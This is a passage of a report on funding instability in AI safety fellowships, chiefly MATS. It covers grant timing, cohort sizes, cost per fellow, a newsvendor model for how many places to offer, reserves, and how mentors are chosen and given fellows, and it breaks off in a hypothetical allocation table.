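# Mentor Retention and Cohort Selection in AI Safety Fellowships with Unstable Funding

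## How an AI safety fellowship works and who pays for it

AI safety is research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term program, usually a few months long, in which newcomers to the field do research under an experienced researcher, their mentor. Fellows normally receive a stipend. Philanthropic funders cover most of the cost through fixed-term grants, which the organiser must ask them to renew. Recruiting mentors and choosing fellows take months, so the organiser often has to start preparing the next cohort (all the fellows in one run of the program) before knowing what the next grant will pay for.

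The largest program is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, which operates in Berkeley and London. In January 2026, MATS (2026) reported that it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. Most of the public numbers on how fellowships work also come from MATS. AI Safety Camp is a part-time, mostly online program in which small teams form around a project lead. It once nearly shut down for lack of money. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches mentors with part-time, remote participants. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, runs a fellowship for researchers from fields that study intelligent behavior in natural and social systems. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship.

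### What fellows, mentors, staff and funders put in

Fellows usually work forty hours a week. For the twelve weeks of Summer 2026, MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, a private room, catered meals, travel and a place in a shared office. For Summer 2027, it advertises a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget. The computing budget pays for the rented processors or model access that experiments on language models require.

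The mentor provides research direction. Most mentors hold a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a university and fit supervision around it. A stream consists of one mentor, or a few working together, and the fellows they select. MATS's *Summer 2026* tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Beyond that, streams differ a lot. For example, some mentors assign the project, while others let the fellow propose one. Mentors get research assistance, practice at supervising, and an early look at people they might hire, but they give up time they could have spent on their own research.

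Staff handle housing, events and admissions. Some are research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors weekly, track progress and help with stuck projects. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe how that role began in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. In autumn 2023 a staff member held a weekly check-in with each fellow of one mentor, Ethan Perez, and sent Perez a report on what was going well and badly. Perez found that the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. After the following winter's cohort, the median mentor valued research management at $3,000 and the median fellow at $1,000. These are self-reported guesses, but they suggest that staff time partly substitutes for mentor time, which is hard to buy.

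Funders pay for nearly all of this. On Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects, MATS asked for money for stipends, housing, offices, food, computing, events, travel, contractors and payroll. It estimated that the whole program cost about $35,000 per fellow, not counting staff time. It had eight full-time staff then. MATS also told donors that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), had recently covered its runway, meaning its staff and fixed costs, for 12 months. The grant did not cover another cohort, so MATS could pay its staff for a year and still have no fellows.

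### One cohort, from grant to extension

The Winter 2023-24 MATS cohort is a useful example because the staff wrote it up at length and the main grants are public. MATS chose mentors before fellows. Researchers filled in an expression of interest, and the executive team picked among them. Rocket and colleagues say the main reason for this order was that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. They also give a financial reason: the number of fellows depended on how much MATS raised, which depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. MATS therefore needed mentors to help attract funding before it could tell them how many fellows they could have.

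MATS then published the mentors' names and invited applications, due on November 10, 2023 for Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), and on November 17 for most other mentors. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) records two grants awarded that month, totalling $2,641,368, to BERI, the nonprofit that held MATS's money until MATS incorporated on its own. Open Philanthropy recommended another $732,631 for AI Safety Support, which paid the fellows' stipends. Good Ventures gives only the month of the award, so outsiders can't tell whether MATS had its answer by the November 10 deadline. With a deadline that early in the month, though, MATS is unlikely to have waited for the award before inviting applications.

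MATS did not have enough money to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so its executive team rationed places among the mentors. Of 429 applicants, 63 got a place. Nanda's stream began on November 20 with a month of remote training, for which 24 trainees received $4,800 each and another 15 received nothing because funds were short. Ryan Kidd, now MATS's co-executive director, later thanked donors on Manifund for paying for the equivalent of 8.5 additional fellows.

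The in-person research phase ran from January 8 to March 15, 2024. Fifty fellows then applied for an extension of supported work from April 1 to July 19, and MATS accepted 36. MATS had promised fellows less for this phase than for any other. The executive team considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on a written research plan, and whether the fellow had found outside funding, typically from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker. MATS valued outside funding as an external check on the research, but this approach left fellows with the funding risk. In surveys, fellows rated funding as a bigger obstacle to a career in the field at the end of the program than at the start.

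So mentors' names and application deadlines went out early, the number of places stayed open until the budget was clear, and the extension depended on somebody else's grant. The call for applications named 17 mentors. Rocket and colleagues later list 23, leaving out three of the original 17 and including nine who were not in the call. The differences may not have been due to money.

The next two cohorts followed a similar order. Kidd was still raising money for Summer 2024 after 1,220 people had applied, and he told donors that MATS hoped to announce more mentors as it confirmed more funding. He later wrote that the summer program needed no more funding. The program began on June 17, and MATS dates a $3,000,000 payment from its main funder to June 11. That payment and another $382,029 in November add up to the total in Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0, 7.0*, which covers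 Summer 2024 and the following winter. MATS therefore made offers before most of the money arrived, although the funder may already have committed it, since cash usually follows a commitment by some weeks. The Winter 2024-25 research phase ran from January 6 to March 14, and Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025), a further $2,321,550 for that cohort's research projects, has an award date of March 2025.

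MATS has since begun funding the extension itself, so its commitments to fellows last longer. About 75% of fellows now continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS estimates that extensions account for around 60% of all fellow-time. MATS's *Summer 2022* page, which also gives the current terms, lists a monthly budget of $7,680 for an extension fellow's stipend and housing and $8,000 for computing. That comes to about $94,000 over the default six months if the fellow uses the full allowance, compared with $27,000 in stipend and computing for the main phase of Summer 2026. The support advertised to people applying for that summer in December 2025 could last until roughly September 2027.

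### How MATS grew

On Manifund, MATS said it had grown early on from 30 fellows and 5 mentors to 60 fellows and 15 mentors. The program's cohort pages list 31 fellows and 7 mentors for the first full-scale cohort. The table draws on those pages, including *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2023*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. The Winter 2023-24 row comes from Rocket and colleagues, whose headline figure is 20 mentors, although they name 23. The estimate for the next two cohorts comes from an announcement by MATS (2025).

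| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 | about 80-90 each | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (as announced) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of fellows roughly quadrupled in four years, while the number of mentors grew fourteenfold. Part of this difference comes from how mentors are counted. In Summer 2026, one "megastream" pooled many mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. They shared an application and often supervised projects jointly, so not every listed mentor had their own fellows. Still, the number of mentors has grown so much faster than the number of fellows that a shortage of willing mentors probably isn't what limits the program's size.

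MATS also runs more often than it did in March 2025, when it had two cohorts a year. Its latest schedule has overlapping cohorts starting on September 28, 2026, January 19, 2027 and June 1, 2027. The autumn cohort finished on December 4, 2026, and its extension is due to start the same month. MATS had scheduled final offers for the winter cohort for November, and applications for the summer cohort open on December 17. A grant that failed to arrive now would affect three cohorts at different stages, plus any Summer 2026 fellows still on extensions.

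### Dependence on one funder

In MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the organisation lists its gifts by donor and date. For 2025 the cash adds up as follows.

| Source of 2025 cash gifts | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, through two intermediary charities | $15,453,260 |
| Good Ventures | $4,558,450 |
| All other donors | $879,694 |
| Total | $20,891,404 |

The foundation Good Ventures makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, so for an organiser the two are effectively one decision-maker. Together they gave $20,011,710, or 95.8% of the total. These figures show money received rather than the cost of the year's cohorts, since their 2025 support included a grant meant to last two years. The next largest donors were BERI, with $450,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $289,000.

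The 95.8% figure is, if anything, an underestimate. BERI had earlier passed Open Philanthropy's grants on to MATS, and some of its $450,000 may have the same origin. MATS's listed gifts also omit the March 2025 award for research projects, presumably because it went to AI Safety Support, which Good Ventures also names as the recipient. The 2024 list shows $4.0 million out of $6.2 million, or 65%, coming from Coefficient Giving. Another $1.5 million came through BERI, and counting it would bring the share to 89%.

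Smaller programs draw on the same source. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1,686,290 for the PIBBSS summer fellowship in April 2025, and in May $350,000 for a summer fellowship at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and $244,728 for one at the University of Chicago. Each grant has 2025 in its title, which suggests that the organisers had to ask again for 2026. Because these fellowships share a funder, a change in its priorities could affect several of them in the same season, just when a mentor or applicant let down by one would be looking for another.

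A fellowship can depend on one funder without its funding being unstable. Coefficient Giving has supported MATS repeatedly since at least June 2023, in growing amounts. But MATS has no fallback, because all its other donors in 2025 together gave only enough for about 25 fellows at the old estimate of $35,000 each, not counting staff pay.

No causal study has measured how this uncertainty affects a fellowship, but it could do so in four ways. Mentors may drop out or supervise for another program if they can't find out how many fellows they will have. Application and offer dates may slip while the organiser waits for a funding decision. The acceptance rate changes with the number of places, even if the applicants are the same. Winter 2023-24 had 63 places and an acceptance rate of 15%; with 40 places, the rate would have been 9%. Finally, the quality of applicants could fall if the strongest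 candidates choose a guaranteed job or doctoral place over a fellowship that may not run.

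## Planning a cohort before its money is confirmed

How much an organiser can promise before the next grant arrives depends on what the current grant covers. A runway grant covers staff and fixed costs for a set period, whether or not a cohort runs. A cohort grant pays for one run of the program, including stipends, housing and events. A multi-year general-support grant can pay for all of this, and the organiser can move money between cohorts while it lasts.

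### What each type of grant lets an organiser promise

MATS held a runway grant after Summer 2023, so it could recruit mentors and read applications that autumn without putting staff salaries at risk. But the mentors and applicants were preparing for places that might not exist. A cohort grant, by contrast, lets the organiser promise places, but experienced staff may leave if there is no money to pay them between cohorts.

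Until 2025, Open Philanthropy mostly funded MATS one or two cohorts at a time. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, an entry in a public grants database, lists $1,538,000 for the third cohort alone. The money for Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 came in several pieces. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2,381,609 in May 2024, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $3,382,029 to MATS itself in June. Together, these grants total $5.76 million for two cohorts of about 80-90 fellows each, or $32,000 to $36,000 per fellow.

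Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026) dates a further $709,567 grant to October 2024, and the award for the winter cohort's research projects added $2.3 million in March 2025. If the October grant was for Summer 2024 fellows, as its date suggests, about a third of the $8.8 million for these two cohorts and their follow-on work came after the first cohort had begun. In June 2024, MATS could plan the main phase with some confidence, but not everything fellows might need afterwards.

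Smaller programs can have even less notice. PIBBSS and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative had only a month or two before their 2025 summer fellowships, going by the award dates Good Ventures lists, though the organisers may have heard informally before then.

### What MATS raised in 2023 and 2024, and what a place cost

MATS's updates to donors on Manifund show part of its planning. Donors funded 8.5 extra fellows in Winter 2023-24 at $22,400 each, about $190,000 in all. Without that money, the cohort would have had 54 or 55 fellows instead of 63.

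For Summer 2024, Kidd again expected less money than the ideal program needed, and asked donors to fund additional places at $24,400 each. MATS expected to accept about 3-5% of the 1,220 applicants, or 37 to 61 people. Kidd later reported that the funding gap had closed, and MATS estimates that the cohort had about 80-90 fellows. Late applications could explain a little of the difference, but most of it is probably because MATS planned for a smaller budget than it got.

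Kidd didn't tell donors who had closed the funding gap, but Manifund is unlikely to have contributed much. By late 2024, Manifund donors had supported about 11 extra fellows in total, only 2.5 more than after Winter 2023-24. Open Philanthropy's grants of May and June 2024 are a much more likely source. MATS was already raising money by late 2024 for Summer 2025, for which 48 mentors had expressed interest.

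The price of a place depends on which costs the organiser counts. The marginal cost per place is the extra money needed to add one fellow to a cohort that is running anyway. MATS has quoted both a marginal cost and an average cost for the whole program. The last two rows below come from fundraising posts by Kidd, one for Summer 2025 and one for the 2026 programs.

| Cohort or period | Cost per fellow | What the figure measures |
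| --- | --- | --- |
| After Summer 2023 | $35,000 | Whole program, without staff time |
| Winter 2023-24 | $22,400 | Each extra fellow, calculated afterwards |
| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | Each extra fellow, estimated beforehand |
| Summer 2025 | $35,000 | Each extra fellow, estimated beforehand |
| 2026 programs | $40,800 | Each extra fellow, estimated beforehand |

MATS hasn't published a breakdown that fully explains why the 2023-24 marginal costs were so far below $35,000. Shared costs are the obvious reason, since a sixty-fourth fellow needs a stipend, housing and meals but not another seminar series. Rocket and colleagues report that the stipend also fell from $40 to $30 an hour before Winter 2023-24, or by $4,000 per fellow over ten forty-hour weeks. If MATS based its $35,000 estimate on the old rate, the cut accounts for about a third of the difference.

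The extension may account for some of the rest. MATS generally expected fellows to find outside funding for the spring 2024 extension, so adding a fellow to the main program didn't commit it to paying that person's stipend through the summer. The $35,000, however, was for "the entirety of the program" and may have included an extension.

A low marginal cost per fellow is useful only once someone has paid the cohort's fixed costs. A donor with $190,000 could add eight fellows to a cohort that was already going ahead, but $1.46 million, which is sixty times the marginal cost of $24,400, would not have paid for a cohort of sixty from scratch.

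The same grant also pays for fewer places when fellows are offered more. The Summer 2026 stipend and computing budget totaled $27,000, leaving $13,800 of Kidd's $40,800 for housing, food, travel and other costs. For Summer 2027, MATS advertises $43,200 in stipend and computing alone. If the other costs stay the same, an extra place would cost about $57,000, and the money for 120 extra places at the old price would pay for 86. Some places may cost even more, since MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing in Winter 2027, twice the limit for other fellows. These are limits, so actual spending may be lower.

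### How many places to promise

An organiser who doesn't know the budget must still choose how many places to promise. In an invented example, the organiser thinks funding will cover 40 places with probability 0.3, 60 with probability 0.5, and 80 with probability 0.2. Promising too many means withdrawing offers from people who may have turned down a job or a doctoral place, while promising too few leaves funded places empty.

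Let W be the cost of one withdrawn offer and U the cost of one unused funded place. Let F(q) be the probability that funding covers q places or fewer. Now suppose the organiser has promised q places and considers one more:

- With probability F(q), the money won't cover the extra place, and the organiser must withdraw an offer at cost W.
- With probability 1 − F(q), the money will cover it, and the organiser avoids an unused place and saves U.

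The extra promise is worth making as long as (1 − F(q)) × U is greater than F(q) × W, or equivalently, as long as F(q) is below U / (U + W). The best number to promise is therefore the smallest q for which F(q) reaches that fraction, which is the quantile of the funding distribution at U / (U + W). Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

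If a withdrawn offer is three times as bad as an unused place, the fraction is 1/(1+3), or 0.25. The probability that funding covers 40 places or fewer is 0.3, which is above 0.25, so the organiser should promise 40. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the fraction is 1/(1+1), or 0.5. F(40) is below that and F(60) is 0.8, so the organiser should promise 60. As a check, the table shows the total expected losses, counting an unused place as 1.

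| Places promised | Expected withdrawn offers | Expected unused places | Total cost if W = 3 | Total cost if W = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 60 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| 80 | 22 | 0 | 66 | 22 |

The best number of places to promise drops from 60 to 40 if a withdrawn offer is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an unused place. Promising 80 makes sense only if a withdrawn offer is less than a quarter as bad as an unused place, which is hard to believe when the person has resigned from a job. The average number of funded places, 58, doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't account for which mistake is worse.

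A waitlist reduces the loss from promising too few places. For example, the organiser promises 40 places, ranks the next 40 candidates, and offers them places as money arrives. Some will have taken other work by then, and a replacement may be a weaker match for the mentor. If the waitlist recovers a share r of the value of each place that would otherwise go unused, the loss from each such place falls from U to (1 − r) × U, and the organiser uses the lower figure in the same rule.

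Without a waitlist, the organiser who considers the two mistakes equally bad would have promised 60. If a waitlist recovers half the value, the fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and the answer is still 60. If it recovers 60%, the fraction falls to 0.29 and the answer becomes 40, with the change coming at about 57%. So a waitlist can justify fewer firm promises, but only if most of the people on it will still be free and nearly as good a match. MATS did something similar with mentors when it announced some and held back others until it had more money.

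If money left over from a cohort grant goes back to the funder, the organiser loses the funding for any place left empty. Under general support, the organiser can keep that money for the next cohort, or borrow from the next cohort's budget to honour an offer, which makes withdrawn offers rarer. A multi-year grant therefore reduces the harm from offering too few places or too many, even if the organiser is no better at predicting the budget.

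In practice, the probabilities are guesses. The harm from withdrawing offers may also grow faster than the number withdrawn, since withdrawing twenty could put off next year's mentors and applicants in a way that withdrawing one would not. That is a reason to promise fewer places than the formula suggests. The formula counts places, so an organiser who expects some people to decline can send more offers than there are places.

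### The two-year grant of May 2025

In May 2025, Open Philanthropy gave MATS a longer funding commitment. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* reproduces the funder's description of a two-year grant of $23,648,000. MATS's published receipts support this figure, showing that it received $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving on July 23, 2025, $20 less than half the grant.

When Kidd asked donors to support MATS's 2026 programs, he described it as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". But he said it wanted to expand the summer and winter programs from about 100 fellows each to 120, add an autumn fellowship, and start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

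MATS has carried out much of this. Its analysis of Summer 2026 selection gives a cohort size of about 120 fellows, which matches the plan. The autumn cohort also went ahead, with new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations, but it lasted ten weeks, shorter than the summer program. MATS announced it as part of a permanent move to three fellowships a year. Neither that announcement nor MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives the number of fellows.

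It is less clear whether every cohort reached its planned size. MATS counted 446 alumni when Kidd was raising money for 2026 and 631 when it invited applications for Winter 2027, an increase of 185. Two cohorts of 120 would have added 240. This comparison is rough because MATS may count returning fellows only once and may count some fellows late.

The residency took longer to start. MATS opened applications in August 2026 for up to 30 residents a year, each staying 6 to 24 months. It plans to send final offers in late December 2026, and the first residents start in early 2027.

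MATS's spending has outgrown the grant. MATS's *Head of Finance* (2026), a job advertisement from July, puts the annual budget at about $31 million and says that MATS roughly doubles each year. One year's share of the two-year grant covers 38% of that budget. Fixed costs are also rising. MATS had eight full-time staff in late 2023 and 65 by July 2026, and MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) describes plans to fill more than 40 further positions within a year. Paying 40 people $120,000 each, the bottom of the recruiting lead's Berkeley salary range, would add $4.8 million a year. An organiser whose program grows this fast can need to raise more money every year, even with a two-year grant.

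If Coefficient Giving's two-year grant to MATS runs from May 2025, it ends in May 2027, just before the Summer 2027 cohort starts on June 1. If it runs from the first payment, it ends in July, about halfway through that cohort. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the grant has been renewed. Outsiders can infer little from this, because MATS hasn't listed any cash gifts for 2026, not even a second payment from the existing grant. MATS may have a private commitment or enough in reserve.

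Other commitments besides Summer 2027 also outlast the grant. The Winter 2027 program ends on April 10, so fellows with the longest extensions will need support until about April 2028. A resident who starts in early 2027 could stay until early 2029. If the two-year grant began in May 2025, at most five months of it will be left when Summer 2027 applications open.

### Reserves, more funders or longer grants

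A reserve is the most direct protection, but it is expensive at MATS's size. Holding six months of spending would take $15.5 million, more than 17 times what all donors other than Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave in 2025. MATS would have to save most of that from its main funder's grants, and in practice would need the funder's agreement. The new head of finance is supposed to help write a reserve policy and model how cohort size changes with funding.

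A reserve that only guarantees the doubtful places would cost far less. In the invented example, an organiser with a guarantee for 20 places could promise 60 and never have to withdraw an offer. At $40,800 per place, the guarantee would require $816,000. The organiser would need it only if funding came in at the lowest level, which has a probability of 0.3, so the expected cost is about $245,000. A donor too small to pay for a cohort could offer this guarantee.

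Having several funders would help if they made their decisions independently. Kidd has told donors that diverse funding lets MATS run larger programs with a wider range of research. But large programs can have trouble attracting small donors. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, made only a token donation through Manifund because he considered MATS a large funding opportunity and a poor fit for the money he was giving away. Gifts in kind don't change much either. The model access OpenAI donated in March 2026, which MATS valued at $120,000, is worth the full Summer 2027 computing budgets of five fellows.

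A second funder can do more for a small organisation facing a short gap. Kidd supported a Manifund grant to Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organisations, partly because he didn't want it to fail through "short-term financial instability". He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze. The main funder can also encourage others to give. Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million over three years for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and offered to match up to £3 million of its other fundraising one for one. This gave the think tank time to plan and gave other donors a reason to contribute.

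Longer grants would let an organiser promise places and extensions with less risk, but funders have good reasons to keep grants short. A funder that pays for one cohort at a time can look at the results before paying for the next, and can then drop a program that is getting worse or move money to a better one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* works this way for individuals. Fellowships last a year, and fellows can apply to extend if their research stays on topic and the foundation's budget allows. In the new round the foundation has stopped offering tuition and living stipends, which would be harder to do if it had promised them for several years.

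This argument is weaker for a fellowship whose results take a long time to appear. MATS told donors that one reason for its extension is that two months is sometimes too short to identify truly promising researchers. Open Philanthropy didn't wait for each cohort's results, since its May 2024 grants to AI Safety Support paid for the Winter 2024-25 cohort before the Summer 2024 cohort had begun. With three cohorts a year, a funder that decided on each cohort separately would have to approve it when the previous cohort's extension had barely started. By then, the funder could check attendance, fellows' ratings and mentors' opinions, but not whether fellows had gone on to useful careers.

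A funder can give more notice without giving up its right to end funding. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation outside AI safety, reviews its programs regularly and renews only some of them. In March 2026 it announced that it would end its Accelerated Decarbonization program by March 31, 2027, giving participants about a year to make other plans. An AI safety funder could decide on renewal a year before a grant ends. For MATS's two-year grant, the decision would have come in May 2026, before applications closed for the autumn cohort and before they opened for either 2027 cohort.

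## Recruiting mentors and dividing places among them

An organiser who recruits mentors before knowing the budget can promise them help, but not a number of fellows. MATS told donors on Manifund that it advertises mentors' streams, collects applications using questions the mentors write, handles logistics and supports fellows between meetings. Most of this is staff work, so an organiser with a runway grant can offer it before the cohort size is settled. Mentors seem to value this help. In MATS's survey after Winter 2023-24, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of research management. But mentors also need to know how many fellows to expect so they can plan projects.

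### Naming mentors in stages

For Summer 2024, MATS announced some mentors and told donors it hoped to name more as it confirmed additional funding. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant's account of that round, describes getting an email with the mentors' own questions weeks after filling in a general form. Part 1 covered 18 mentors, ten of whom had set questions, and some questions needed answers of several hundred words.

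MATS had little cash of its own in spring 2024. It lists $500,000 in gifts from January through April, enough for about 20 extra places at the $24,400 per place it was quoting. Another $1 million arrived before its main funder's large payment in June. The list leaves out grants to AI Safety Support and anything MATS still held from 2023, so it could afford more than 20 places. Even so, naming every mentor it wanted would have been risky.

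An organiser who names mentors in stages doesn't have to withdraw a mentor after applicants have written long answers for that mentor. Mentors named later probably get fewer good applicants, because some will have put their effort into the first batch and may not apply again.

Funding isn't the only reason to stage a round. In August 2025, MATS had just received half of its two-year grant, yet it still staged the next round. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* invited applications to one stream while the others were due to open later that month, and it called its list of Winter 2026 mentors the "current confirmed list". Mentors confirm at different times, and some want a longer selection process. The staging in 2024 is good evidence of a funding problem only because Kidd said so at the time.

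### Mentors at companies and at nonprofits

The costs MATS listed for donors include payroll and contractors but no fees for mentors, so employers are probably paying for most mentors' time. A company pays its researchers out of revenue and investment, whereas a nonprofit usually depends on grants, often from the same few funders as the fellowship. If AI safety grants shrink, an organiser could lose the money for fellows and some of its nonprofit mentors at the same time. Company mentors are less exposed to that risk, but the organiser can lose them if the company changes its priorities.

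Company mentors also probably need more permission. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, can simply give fellows desks. MATS told Summer 2026 applicants that ARC's fellows would work from ARC's offices, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and often two or three, and spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers. In the stream described in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, most fellows join a mentor's ongoing research. One example project builds safety tests using data from products in use, which an outsider could work with only if OpenAI agreed. The company presumably also has a say in what fellows publish. The description doesn't give the terms, so it is hard to know how much a mentor can decide alone.

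Both kinds of employer can use a fellowship to find staff. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that direct experience of working with a candidate, whether their own or a trusted colleague's, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Supervising a fellow for three months gives a mentor that experience. According to MATS, people in the Summer 2026 megastream, the large pooled stream, often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

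A company can usually afford to hire a good fellow straight away, while a nonprofit may have to raise a grant first. So when funding is tight everywhere, finding a future colleague is less useful to a nonprofit mentor. But Teichman found that companies fill jobs putting safety methods into products mostly from their own engineers, and some large organisations couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits.

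OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own fellowships, which compete with outside programs such as MATS for their researchers' time. OpenAI's fellowship, which uses its own mentors, runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, overlapping with all of MATS's autumn cohort and the start of its winter cohort.

Some mentors work for the funder. MATS lists a program officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving among its mentors, and Constellation says that many of the 25 or more mentors in Astra's strategy and governance stream work at grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving. This lets a funder see fellows' work at first hand, which may make renewal easier. It must also be awkward for the organiser to turn down a mentor from the organisation that supplies most of its budget.

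### How MATS chose mentors for Winter 2024-25

MATS's executive team picked the mentors for Winter 2023-24. MATS then decided to set up an advisory board. By MATS's account, the new procedure for Winter 2024-25 began with an application form that asked prospective mentors about their field, their research and mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise and how many fellows they expected to take. The 87 applicants expected to take 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to have 80.

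MATS listed about 100 potential advisors, cut the list to about 30 and invited them all. Twelve were available. They came from AI companies' safety teams, research nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Advisors mostly rated applicants in fields they knew. For each applicant, they gave a score from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and their level of confidence. They also had to declare conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four reviews, and everyone had at least three except one late applicant, who had one.

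MATS then averaged the scores, taking confidence and conflicts into account. As a rule of thumb, it accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It accepted those who averaged between 5 and 7 only if they would make the cohort's research more varied, partly because it suspected its panel was biased. For neglected fields, it gave more attention to advisors who specialised in them. MATS says it set the two cut-offs partly to get good mentors and partly to get about 80 fellows.

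The number of fellows for each mentor depended on the advisors' scores and recommendations. For returning mentors, MATS also used ratings from its research managers and from past fellows. It had earlier told donors on Manifund that it loosely capped streams whose mentors were less engaged, unless the applicants seemed able to direct themselves.

MATS changed its plan to add one very prominent researcher who came forward after it expected to have finished. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so it offered the spare places to other mentors and to people on a waiting list. It still ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80.

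MATS gives the results by research area. Oversight and control covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the damage if they misbehave. Evaluations test what systems can do or tend to do. Agency is mostly theory about how ideal agents behave and interact. The areas account for 86 of the 87 applicants.

| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
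| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest share accepted. MATS had said after the previous winter that it wanted to shift its research portfolio, which may partly explain the result. A lack of interpretability specialists on the panel can't explain it, since six of the twelve advisors worked in the field. Interpretability made up 28% of the applicants but only 18% of the mentors. Those mentors had the largest streams, so the field still had 23% of the fellows.

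### Willing mentors and highly rated mentors

People in the field often say it lacks mentors. Teichman's interviews for MATS support this. He reports that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others, and that even with funding, each supervisor can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 evidence review, reaches the same conclusion. Yet MATS had requests for nearly three times as many fellows as it could take.

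The 223 is probably too high. Applicants lost nothing by giving a high estimate of how many fellows they would take, and some of those who were accepted went on to take fewer than they could have. But even half of 223, about 111, is well above 80.

A better explanation is that fellowships need less of a senior researcher's time than employers do. An employer needs somebody to supervise a new hire for years, while a fellowship mentor can commit to as little as an hour a week for three months, with a research manager to help. Not all mentors are senior researchers, either. The 18 people in MATS's OpenAI stream include software engineers and a technical program manager. A field can therefore have plenty of willing mentors and still be short of people who can run a team.

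The quality of the willing mentors also matters. If MATS followed its rule of thumb, at most 38 of the 87 applicants averaged 7 or above, and fewer did if it took anyone from the band below. The highly rated mentors may not have been able to use all 80 places, or they may have been able to, and MATS gave some places to lower-rated mentors for variety. Outsiders can't tell which, because MATS doesn't say how many applicants fell in each band.

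MATS struggled to fill the last three places. It had turned down or waitlisted about 49 people who wanted to mentor, but when places came free late in the process, it couldn't find enough mentors and fellows to use them all. By then the people it wanted had presumably made other plans. An organiser whose grant arrives late would be in much the same position, with money for places but too little time to match them with good mentors. So mentors may be plentiful when recruitment opens but scarce a few weeks before the program starts.

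The number of prospective mentors kept growing after that, reaching 115 for Summer 2025 according to a comment under MATS's account. That cohort had 57 mentors, so if they all came through the same call, MATS accepted about half, a slightly larger share than in the winter. It could accept that many because the cohort grew to 98 fellows and each mentor had fewer of them.

Some programs operate with fewer established mentors. AI Safety Camp builds its teams around project leads, and Constellation lets experienced professionals join Astra's strategy and governance stream without a mentor. Places can also stay empty for reasons other than a shortage of mentors or money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have capacity for, though this rests on the author's own research, which wasn't yet public. If this is right, some organisers leave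 places empty when too few applicants meet their standard.

### What a smaller budget does to the choice

An organiser who has to cut places can drop mentors or give each mentor fewer fellows. At the Winter 2024-25 average of two fellows per mentor, a budget for 60 places would support 30 mentors, and a budget for 40 would support 20. With 87 mentor applicants, accepting 20 would mean taking 23% instead of 44%. The cut-off would have to rise, but outsiders can't tell by how much without seeing MATS's scores.

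In a hypothetical fellowship, six people apply to mentor, and the advisors give each one a score, a minimum number of fellows and an ideal number. The organiser hoped for 14 places but has money for only 10.

| Mentor and area | Score | Minimum and ideal | With 14 places | With 10, by score | With 10, minimums first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, control | 9 | 2 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B, evaluations | 8 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
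| C, control | 7.5 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
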